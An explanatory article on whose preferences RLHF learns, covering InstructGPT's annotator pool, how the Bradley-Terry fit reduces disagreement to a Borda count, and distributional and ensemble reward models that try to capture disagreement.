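# Whose preferences RLHF learns: annotators, hidden context and aggregation

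## One reward, many people: how RLHF collects its judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to language models. A language model that has only been pretrained predicts how a text on the internet would continue, while its users want something else, such as an answer or a summary. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns many such choices into a training signal.

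Annotators, often paid contractors, make these choices, and they do not always agree. The usual method still fits a single scoring function to all their choices and then trains the model to score well on it. Whose preferences the model learns therefore depends on who the annotators are and how the fitting handles their disagreements.

### Comparisons, reward model, policy

RLHF has three steps. First, the developer collects comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt with two or more responses and marks the best one or ranks them all. Second, the developer fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. Third, the developer trains the language model (the policy) with reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy toward higher-scoring responses.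 A penalty keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself, the reference policy, because a policy that drifts too far can produce odd responses that the reward model overrates.

What connects the comparisons to the rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise. If r is the reward, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If response a has a reward one point higher than b, the probability that an annotator prefers a is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 73%; a gap of two points gives 88%. Only the gap affects the probability, so adding ten points to every reward changes nothing. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison adds a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice. With a one-point gap, choosing the higher-reward response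 adds a loss of 0.31, and choosing the other adds 1.31.

The function r takes a prompt and a response as inputs, but not an annotator. Suppose 73 out of 100 annotators firmly prefer response a and the other 27 just as firmly prefer b. The best fit is a reward gap of about one point. The best fit is the same if all 100 share the same slight preference for a and each, through haste or inattention, picks it only 73% of the time. The model treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared set of preferences. This is right when they disagree because someone misread or misclicked, but wrong when they want different things.

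### Forty contractors

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF, is old but unusually well documented. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotators, whom it calls labelers, as well as the algorithm. Labelers first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these to get the reference policy. Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so the reward model was trained on far more pairs than prompts.

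About 40 contractors did this work. OpenAI hired them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and selected them with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked model responses, and the researchers measured how often the results matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked about this because it could not legally select contractors by demographics. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own judgements on both flagging and ranking. OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with people doing the job full-time.

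Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary demographic survey. About four gave their nationality as Filipino (22%), four as Bangladeshi (22%) and three as American (17%). Seven other nationalities had one person each (5%). About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and none was over 64. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree. More than half of the team may not have answered, so the survey gives a rough picture of the pool at best.

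Training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which produced no training data and which OpenAI used to test whether the results carried over to other people, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high, given the difficulty of the task. But the screening favoured candidates who ranked responses as the researchers did, and people who agree with the same third party tend to agree with one another, so the rates are not a good estimate of how far the public agrees about good answers. Candidates who consistently ranked responses differently from the researchers, for good reasons or bad, were less likely to be hired and so to be counted in the 72.6%.

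Screening cannot explain the second figure, though, because the held-out labelers skipped the test and still agreed more often than the screened group did. They did, however, come from the same vendors as the training labelers. The prompts probably matter too. The contractors tagged about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as asking for opinionated content and about 1% as asking for a moral judgement. With this mix, an agreement rate mostly measures whether people agree on what makes a decent summary or story.

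An agreement rate is also ambiguous in the same way as the Bradley-Terry fit. Labelers would agree 72.6% of the time if each independently picked the favoured response 84% of the time on every pair, or if a fixed 84% of a large pool always held one view and the other 16% always held the opposite view. Telling these cases apart requires repeated judgements that can be traced to individual labelers, but OpenAI paid for only one label on most InstructGPT comparisons, so those pairs could not reveal any disagreement.

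Ouyang and colleagues have some evidence that their particular choice of 40 labelers did not matter much. They split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen group and 72.4% on the groups used for training. The held-out labelers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers. These results are somewhat reassuring, but they only test generalisation from one set of the vendors' contractors to another. The researchers call for work on broader groups and on questions where people disagree.

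### "Who are we aligning to?"

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" has a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", which answers that question more candidly than most later documents on the subject. The model learned the preferences of the labelers, who produced the demonstrations and rankings, and of the researchers, who wrote the labeling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The researchers had considerable influence. During training they told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and for the final evaluations they reversed that order. A labeler who followed both sets of instructions would have ranked some of the same responses differently, even if their own preferences hadn't changed.

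OpenAI's customers also influenced which questions the labelers judged, because most of the prompts came from them. Labelers had to guess what a customer wanted from the text alone, without seeing where the answer would appear. The customers were not a representative group. For most of the project, people got access to OpenAI's API through a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees, which biased the user base toward the company's own networks.

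The authors do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, a question that social choice theorists later took up. They say that no system can align to everyone's preferences at once. They also doubt that the average preference is the right target, and write that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, it may be right to give more weight to labelers from that group. The training did not do this. Each labeler's weight in the loss depended on how many comparisons that labeler supplied.

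### Does a different pool produce a different model?

Most of this matters only if changing the annotators changes the trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether it does in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a platform for research participants. Each person read five prompts, each with a model's response, and rated every response on a five-point scale for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-response pairs, with about three raters per pair.

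The groups rated the same responses differently. In an ordinal regression that controlled for the other traits, men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Members of the same group also disagreed substantially. Each group's Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

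Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. Models trained on liberal ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative ratings. Training on White rather than Black participants' ratings gave a difference of 0.046. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's. All three differences, of about three to five percentage points, are statistically significant.

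So the pool does change the model, but not by a great deal. In the same study, fine-tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings cut toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning at all, about seven times the gap between women's and men's ratings. The treatment of conflicting ratings mattered more than the raters' gender:

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
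| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater per pair | −0.146 |
| Only pairs with full consensus | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a signal that majority voting discards. The consensus row is weak evidence for this, since raters differed on about 85% of pairs and dropping those leaves little to train on. The comparison between averaging and majority voting is better evidence. Both reduce each pair to a single label, but averaging does nearly as well as keeping every judgement, so having fewer examples probably doesn't fully explain why majority voting does worse.

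These numbers may not carry over to RLHF as companies practise it. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering, so people probably disagreed about them more than they would about answers to everyday requests. The fine-tuning used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. It matched human experts 85% of the time, but "more emotionally aware" still means more emotionally aware by GPT-4o-mini's standard, and a conservative or Black participant might have ranked the resulting models differently. The study shows that the make-up of the pool affects the model, but it leaves open which group would be happier with the outcome.

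### What developers disclose now

Outsiders can rarely check who is in a commercial annotator pool. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they had made public about their flagship models of mid-2025. Twelve of its yes-or-no indicators concern how a company acquires its data. OpenAI satisfied 8% of these (one indicator), Amazon 17%, Anthropic 25%, and Google and Meta 33% each. The mean was 31%, raised by IBM's score of 100%.

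These scores also cover web crawling and licensed text, so they are only a rough guide to openness about annotators, and the individual entries are more informative. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the same index, OpenAI did not disclose the instructions it gives to the people who produce its training data, and it scored zero on their pay, location and labor protections. In 2022, by contrast, the company had published its screening criteria, excerpts of its instructions and a table of nationalities. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the documentation of Claude 4, which identifies the suppliers of data only by kind, as labeling services, paid contractors and users who opted in. No indicator covers annotators' age or politics, or how often they disagree, so even a company with a perfect score might not have disclosed these things.

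Some of the judging has moved from people to models. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model gives feedback on responses according to principles the developer has written in advance. Whose preferences the model learns then depends on who wrote those principles. Ali and colleagues object that the method bypasses human disagreement and may enforce a narrow set of values. The approach is still in use in some form. The newsletter *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Opus 5 to follow values the company had defined in a constitution, and otherwise disclosed little about the training.

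OpenAI has given the public some say in that process. Its Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. A fuller exercise, described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), followed in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts where the ideal behaviour is debatable. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

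OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so part of the 80% agreement may come from that training and not from the text of the Spec. The figure is also an average, so it would be the same whether every participant departed from the Spec on a fifth of the rankings or a few groups departed from it on most of them. OpenAI left disagreement within the crowd to future research. Participants had to read English, and they never saw the changes that researchers and models drafted from their answers. OpenAI then decided internally which proposals to adopt, defer or set aside. It weighed them against product plans, safety policy and risks such as mass political persuasion, which a person ranking four answers to one prompt had little reason to consider.

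## What the standard fit does with disagreement: hidden context and the Borda count

The Bradley-Terry fit gives each response one reward even when annotators want different things, so it applies some rule for combining their views, whether or not the developer meant to choose one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that, under idealised conditions, the fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rate of winning against the others.

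### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the benefit of a response as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context, meaning anything that affects the annotator's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. They describe four sources of hidden context. The annotator may know facts that the model does not, such as the date. The developer may have mixed objectives. For example, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains some comparisons made for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the pooled data do not record which is which. Annotators may have different values, in which case z is who the annotator is. Finally, people choose irrationally or carelessly, which one can represent as a random error in how they judge each response.

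In all four cases, the data show only p(a, b), the share of contexts in which a beats b, with ties counted as half. That share does not show which of the four sources caused a disagreement.

### The theorem and its key step

The Borda count of a response a is the average of p(a, b) over all the responses b it could be compared with. The theorem is that r(a) is greater than r(b) exactly when a has the higher Borda count. It assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give each response any number, and pairs drawn uniformly from a fixed set of responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for other fixed ways of sampling responses, where responses sampled more often count for more in the average.

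The proof is short. Raising r(a) slightly changes the loss in proportion to the gap between how often the model predicts a will win and how often it does win, averaged over opponents. At the best fit no small change helps, so that gap is zero:

average over c of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(c)))) = average over c of p(a, c)

The left side is the predicted average win rate of a, and the right side is its Borda count. The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count always gets a higher reward. Only the averages have to match, so the fit can get an individual pair badly wrong if errors on other pairs offset it.

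In practice, developers often add a small penalty on large rewards. Without it, a response that always won would get an infinite reward. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the penalty adds a term proportional to r(a) to the left side, and that responses are still ranked by Borda count.

This mathematics predates language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Both assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley-Terry model. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues stated the link to Borda in nearly its current form in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (2009), and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to RLHF.

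Real reward models break the second assumption, because one network scores every response and changing one reward changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that, when rewards are linear in fixed features, the fit for some populations ranks one response above another that every annotator prefers. The Borda count never does this. A trained network may therefore not produce the ranking the theorem describes.

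In a simple simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count. They numbered the responses from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response had a utility equal to its number for every annotator. From 0.8 up, its utility was twice its number for half the annotators and zero for the rest. Average utility therefore keeps rising past 0.8, while the Borda count drops at that point from about 0.9 to about 0.5.

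### The Pell Grant example

Whether this is bad depends on what one wanted instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the Borda count with average utility, using the example of a company whose chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, and 80% of the users are high-income.

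Suppose the information is worth +10 to each low-income user and −1 to everyone else, for whom it is clutter, and omitting it is worth 0. Including it has an average utility of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so it is the better choice by that standard. But it wins only 20% of comparisons. The fit therefore gives including it a lower reward than omitting it, by a difference of ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39, and the policy learns to leave the grants out.

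Now suppose the information is worth only +2 to low-income users. The average falls to −0.4, so omitting the information becomes the better choice. Every user still gives the same answer as before, so the data and the reward don't change. No procedure that uses only these comparisons can choose correctly in both cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any deterministic procedure, even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, will fail, for some population, to rank responses by average utility. Average utility is not identifiable from such comparisons, so a better loss function would not fix the problem. Different data might, such as ratings of how much people care or several comparisons from each annotator.

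People with weak preferences sometimes choose the other way, so how consistently people choose reveals something about how much they care, but less than one might expect. If each user chose according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, low-income users, who value the information at +10, would already pick it 99.995% of the time. Raising its value to them from 10 to 100 would lift average utility from 1.2 to 19.2 but change the overall win rate by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with just two annotators and two responses, an algorithm's error in estimating the mean reward can be arbitrarily large.

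### When Borda and average utility agree

In some cases, the Borda count and average utility give the same ranking. This happens when each response's utility to an annotator is its average over all annotators plus random noise, provided the noise is independent across responses, has the same distribution for each, and meets a mild condition on its shape. Normally distributed noise meets that condition. So the standard fit is fine for misreadings and lapses of attention, if these are about equally likely for every response.

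The Pell Grant example fails the test because what remains is +8.8 or −2.2 for including the information but always 0 for omitting it. Independence is also unlikely when annotators have settled tastes, since one who dislikes a long answer will probably dislike the next long one. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so when they fail, the rankings may or may not agree.

Another result in the same paper shows how the Borda count differs from average utility. A response's Borda count equals the average, over annotators, of its percentile in each annotator's ranking of the candidates, while average utility uses the raw utilities. If an annotator's utilities are roughly normally distributed, moving a response from the mean to one standard deviation above it raises its percentile from 50 to 84. Moving it from two standard deviations above the mean to four raises its percentile only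 from 98 to just under 100. Intense preferences therefore count for less under the Borda count than under average utility.

For the low-income students this is a defect. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A method that followed average utility would give a few fanatics a lot of influence, and people can easily claim to care more than others do. The percentile is a crude limit on that influence, and developers who want to remove it should have another limit in mind.

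### The answer depends on the candidates

A response's percentile depends on which other responses are ranked with it. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them as Y, Z, X.

| Response | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

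Y has the highest Borda count, so it gets the highest reward, even though majorities prefer X to Y and X to Z. Y's reward is 0.31 higher than X's, so the fitted model predicts that Y beats X about 58% of the time. In the data, Y loses to X 60% of the time. Without Z, which nobody ranks first, X's reward would be 0.41 higher than Y's.

Training can magnify such small gaps in reward. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues describe, it multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(β × reward), where a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference policy. At β = 10, a gap of 0.31 multiplies the odds of Y against X by about 21.

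Y is a defensible winner because no annotator ranks it last, while 40% rank X last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda tends to favour this kind of compromise, and that critics say it favours bland options over distinctive ones. Maskin defends the rule more strongly in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. The economist Kenneth Arrow had required that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two. Maskin argues that this is too strict because it prevents the group's ranking from reflecting how strongly people feel. Here the 40% place Z between Y and X, which is some evidence that they care more about the difference between X and Y than the 60% do.

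That evidence is only as good as the set of candidates, though, and in RLHF the candidates are usually whatever a language model generated. Language models repeat themselves. If we add three near-copies of X to the example, and annotators split evenly between any two versions of it, X's average win rate becomes 0.54 and Y's becomes 0.52. X now wins, even though no annotator has changed their mind.

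Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit has this weakness and propose a fix. They weight each response by the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, then multiply each comparison's loss by the weights of both responses. Near-copies then split the weight of a single response. If the four versions of X split one response's weight this way, Y wins again, as it did before the copies were added.

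They tried this on the prompt "Describe Paris", with GPT-4o-mini writing the descriptions and playing three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art had the highest once they added near-duplicates. With the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed. They built this case to show the problem, and they say it does not tell us how common near-duplicates are in practice. The fix also needs a measure of distance between responses, so someone has to decide whether two answers that differ by one "not" are close together.

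### Reasons to misreport

Because the result depends on the other candidates, annotators also have a reason to lie. In the original example, the 60% who favour X end up with Y. If slightly more than a third of them falsely mark Z above Y, Y's average win rate drops below 0.6 and X wins. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can be manipulated this way, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Contractors whose employer checks their labels probably have little motive to try it, but users who rate a chatbot's answers about politics might have more.

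Fitting a separate reward to each annotator does not remove the problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that does this and then maximises a cautious estimate of average utility. In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can almost completely ruin the policy by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

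Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, any method that prevents labelers from ever gaining by lying achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case, where k is the number of labelers. With 40 labelers, that is at most one fortieth. The worst case is a contrived population, and the loss may be much smaller in real ones.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses the random dictatorship, a simple rule that resists manipulation. For each choice, the rule draws one annotator at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and the model does what that annotator would do. An annotator's report matters only when that annotator is drawn, so annotators never gain by misreporting their preferences. If utilities are linear in known features, a single model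 can reproduce the rule's average effect, exactly or arbitrarily closely.

The rule does badly when a few people care a lot and many people care a little the other way. This happens in the Pell Grant case, where the chatbot would mention the grants 20% of the time, for an average utility of 0.24 out of a possible 1.2. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily severe. They found only a limited loss on four datasets of real choices, including one in which 2,387 annotators compared language-model responses, because preferences there did not have this lopsided pattern.

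They also prove that ordinary, pooled RLHF gives nobody a reason to lie if labelers choose without noise, utilities are linear, and the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. This is compatible with the X, Y, Z example because the proof concerns a model that chooses between two given responses with the probabilities the fit predicts. If an annotator lies about Y and Z, that model becomes more likely to choose the one they like less whenever the pair comes up. In the example, training instead pushes the policy toward whichever response scores highest, and the lie changes which one that is. The proof is therefore less reassuring the harder a developer optimises against the reward.

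### Does one label per pair rescue the majority?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, object that the Borda result describes data developers do not have. Labels cost money, so usually only one person judges each pair, which makes every p(a, b) in the dataset 0 or 1. Xiao and colleagues prove that, if every pair has exactly one label and some response wins all its comparisons, the fit gives that response the highest reward. This follows from the Borda count, since no response can have an average win rate above 100%. They offer this result as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice.

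The theorem is correct, but it applies to the winner among the sampled labels, which need not be the majority's choice. When annotators split 60–40, a single label contradicts the majority 40% of the time. Suppose a different random annotator labels each pair in the X, Y, Z example. X wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and Y wins both of its with probability 40%, since it always beats Z. The remaining 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same reward. Y, the Borda winner, therefore gets the highest reward more often than X, even though a majority of the population prefers X to each of the other two.

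If one annotator ranks all three, as InstructGPT's labelers did with their batches of responses, the winner is simply that annotator's favourite, which is X 60% of the time. A reward model is also trained on thousands of similar prompts labelled by different people. To the extent that it generalises across them, it averages their labels, which brings back the fractional win rates that the one-label assumption removed. So the reply explains less of RLHF's success than its authors suggest. They concede that the property is "largely incidental", a by-product of what labels cost.

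Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers who collect several labels per pair take the majority label first and fit the rewards to that. This replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. X then has two wins, Y one and Z none, so X gets the highest reward. A response that beats every other by majority always ranks first under this rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments already reduce their labels to majority votes, so some models described as ordinary RLHF may have been trained under Copeland's rule rather than Borda's.

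Majority voting produces the same label whether 51% or 99% of annotators agree, so the size of the majority is lost. Ali and colleagues' experiment, in which majority voting reduced toxicity less than averaging did, suggests that this lost information can matter. In the Pell Grant example, both methods give the same answer, but only the ordinary fit reflects the one comparison in five that favoured the grants.

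## Modelling disagreement instead of averaging it

Averaging and majority voting both reduce people's judgements of a response to a single number. A developer could instead track how much the judgements differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who linked the standard fit to the Borda count, also proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), which does this by training a reward model to give each response a distribution of possible rewards. The wider the distribution, the more the response's value depends on hidden context, such as who is judging it.

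### A distribution for every response

In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response and treats the reward as normally distributed. The predicted chance that a beats b is the chance that a random draw from a's distribution exceeds a random draw from b's:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The loss is the negative log probability of the annotator's choice, as in the Bradley-Terry fit. A Bradley-Terry model can represent a split vote only as a small gap in reward, while DPL can also represent it as a large gap between two means with a lot of spread around them.

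Suppose response A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, while B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap in means of 0.5, divided by √4.25 ≈ 2.06, is 0.24, so the model predicts that A wins about 60% of the time. A developer who maximises the mean picks A. A risk-averse developer might instead compare the 1% quantiles, the rewards that each response falls below only 1% of the time. These are −3.65 for A and −0.66 for B, so this developer picks B. B has the higher reward at any quantile below about 37%, so choosing it does not require much caution.

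The categorical version replaces the normal curve with probabilities over ten evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1. The loss uses the probability that a reward drawn for response a is higher than one drawn for the other response, with ties counting as half. This version can represent a response that half the annotators love and half hate, which a normal curve would show as one broad hump.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also define r-squared, a summary measure for a whole dataset. It is the variance of the mean rewards across responses, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within responses. A value of 1 means the visible text explains all the variation in reward, and a lower value means hidden context explains more of it. For A and B alone it would be 0.03, because their means are close and A's distribution is wide.

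### The 2023 experiments

The first test used the simulation from the previous section. DPL correctly gave wide distributions to the responses numbered above 0.8, on which annotators disagreed.

The second test used HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. In the original data, the prompt usually reveals the objective, because people testing for harm asked for harmful things. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite objective. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a reward model without giving it the objective behind each label.

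In the mean-and-variance version, r-squared was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. In the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixing, since r-squared was lowest on the combined labels. But an r-squared value alone doesn't show whether labels mix objectives, because 0.53 came from the combined labels in one version and from the harmlessness labels in the other. The categorical version's training included a small bonus for spread-out distributions, which probably lowered its r-squared.

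The researchers also collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

| Reward model | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
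|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, using the 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, using the 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

DPL alone did worse than the standard model. The improvement came from adding risk aversion, which penalises responses that score well on one objective but badly on the other. This lowered helpfulness accuracy by about two points. For the mean-and-variance version, the improvement over the standard model is nine pairs out of 187, so chance may account for some of it. The categorical result is more convincing. Nobody trained a chatbot on these rewards, so the experiment shows only which responses training would have rewarded.

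It also tests two known objectives rather than a diverse group of people. Risk aversion is harder to justify when the hidden context is who someone is. In the Pell Grant example, including the information was worth +10 to low-income users and −1 to the rest. The 1% quantile is −1 for including it and 0 for omitting it, so a risk-averse developer leaves it out. But we could just as well set the value of including it to 0 for everyone. Omitting it is then worth −10 to low-income users and +1 to the rest, so the same rule now includes it. Every user makes the same choices on both scales, so we cannot tell from comparisons which scale is right.

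### Can comparisons reveal the spread?

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) object in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that when rewards are modelled as normal distributions, comparisons alone do not identify the means and standard deviations. Doubling all of them, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves every predicted probability the same.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because a shared rescaling changes neither the ranking by quantile nor r-squared. It multiplies every quantile by the same factor, and it multiplies both variances in r-squared equally.

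A stronger version of the objection is that each prompt could have its own scale without changing the fit, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. If we double the numbers for A and B and leave all other prompts alone, the predicted 60% doesn't change, but A's standard deviation rises from 2 to 4. If a response to another prompt has a standard deviation of 3, it ranks as more contested than A before the doubling and less contested after it. Risk-averse selection among answers to one prompt is unaffected, but ranking prompts by how contested they are, or computing r-squared over many prompts, depends on the network having learned comparable scales across prompts. It may well have done so, because one network scores all the prompts, but the comparisons don't guarantee it.

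Fang and colleagues fix the scale with extra labels. For each response, they ask whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 69% of judgements put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean must be 1.0 and its standard deviation 2.0, as they are for A. For B, the shares would be 84% and 16%. The two shares determine the mean and standard deviation of each response separately, so this also removes the problem of each prompt having its own scale.

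They tested the method on four datasets with split votes, using small Llama models. After training on one of these, MultiPref, the ordinary normal model scored 73.2% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the anchored versions scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. When they trained a chatbot against each reward, performance deteriorated with the ordinary normal model but not with the anchored versions. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, one of the anchored versions trained on MultiPref did slightly worse than a plain Bradley-Terry model, scoring 58.2% against 59.3%.

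These results don't show that the anchored models measure human disagreement better. The extra labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, so the anchored models were trained on information that the models they were compared with lacked. Each response also got a single machine score, which was either above or below each threshold, whereas the proof requires the share of judgements that fall above each threshold. And RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better response, not whether its spread matches the spread of people's opinions. Asking several people whether each response is poor, acceptable or good would test the idea more directly.

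DPL has another problem, which anchors do not solve. Its loss draws the two rewards independently, although a single annotator judges both responses. Suppose half the annotators like long answers and half like short ones, and everyone agrees that the first of two long answers is better than the second. Each long answer then wins half its comparisons with a short one, so the version that uses normal distributions must give all three answers the same mean reward. It therefore predicts an even split between the two long answers, even though everyone prefers the first. The categorical version can fit these data, but only by representing all the disagreement as variation in the short answer's reward.

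### Several reward models at once

An ensemble of reward models avoids this. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2025 paper by Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira, proposes fitting several reward functions so that, for every pair of responses, the share of functions that score one higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In the example above, half the functions would rank the better long answer first, the other long answer second and the short one last. The other half would rank the short answer first, followed by the two long ones in the same order. Each function evaluates both responses in a pair, as an annotator does. The method needs the vote shares but not the annotators' identities. A developer could train a different policy on each function.

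Vote shares don't always determine which functions to include, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example, restated here with a short, a medium and a long answer. Suppose half the annotators rank them short, medium, long and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 50–50, and the medium answer is the compromise. If instead half rank them medium, short, long and the other half long, short, medium, every pair still splits 50–50, but the short answer is the compromise. An ensemble could therefore match the data perfectly and represent the wrong population. DPL has the same problem, because it would give all three answers equal means, and then any standard deviations fit. Asking each annotator to rank all three answers would distinguish the two populations.

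### What annotators disagree about

A wide distribution shows that judgements differ, but not why. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. It also distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied those sources in practice. They obtained the individual judgements behind two public datasets, MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where they had at most slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, more than one of which can apply to a pair.

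| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Compliance against refusal | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

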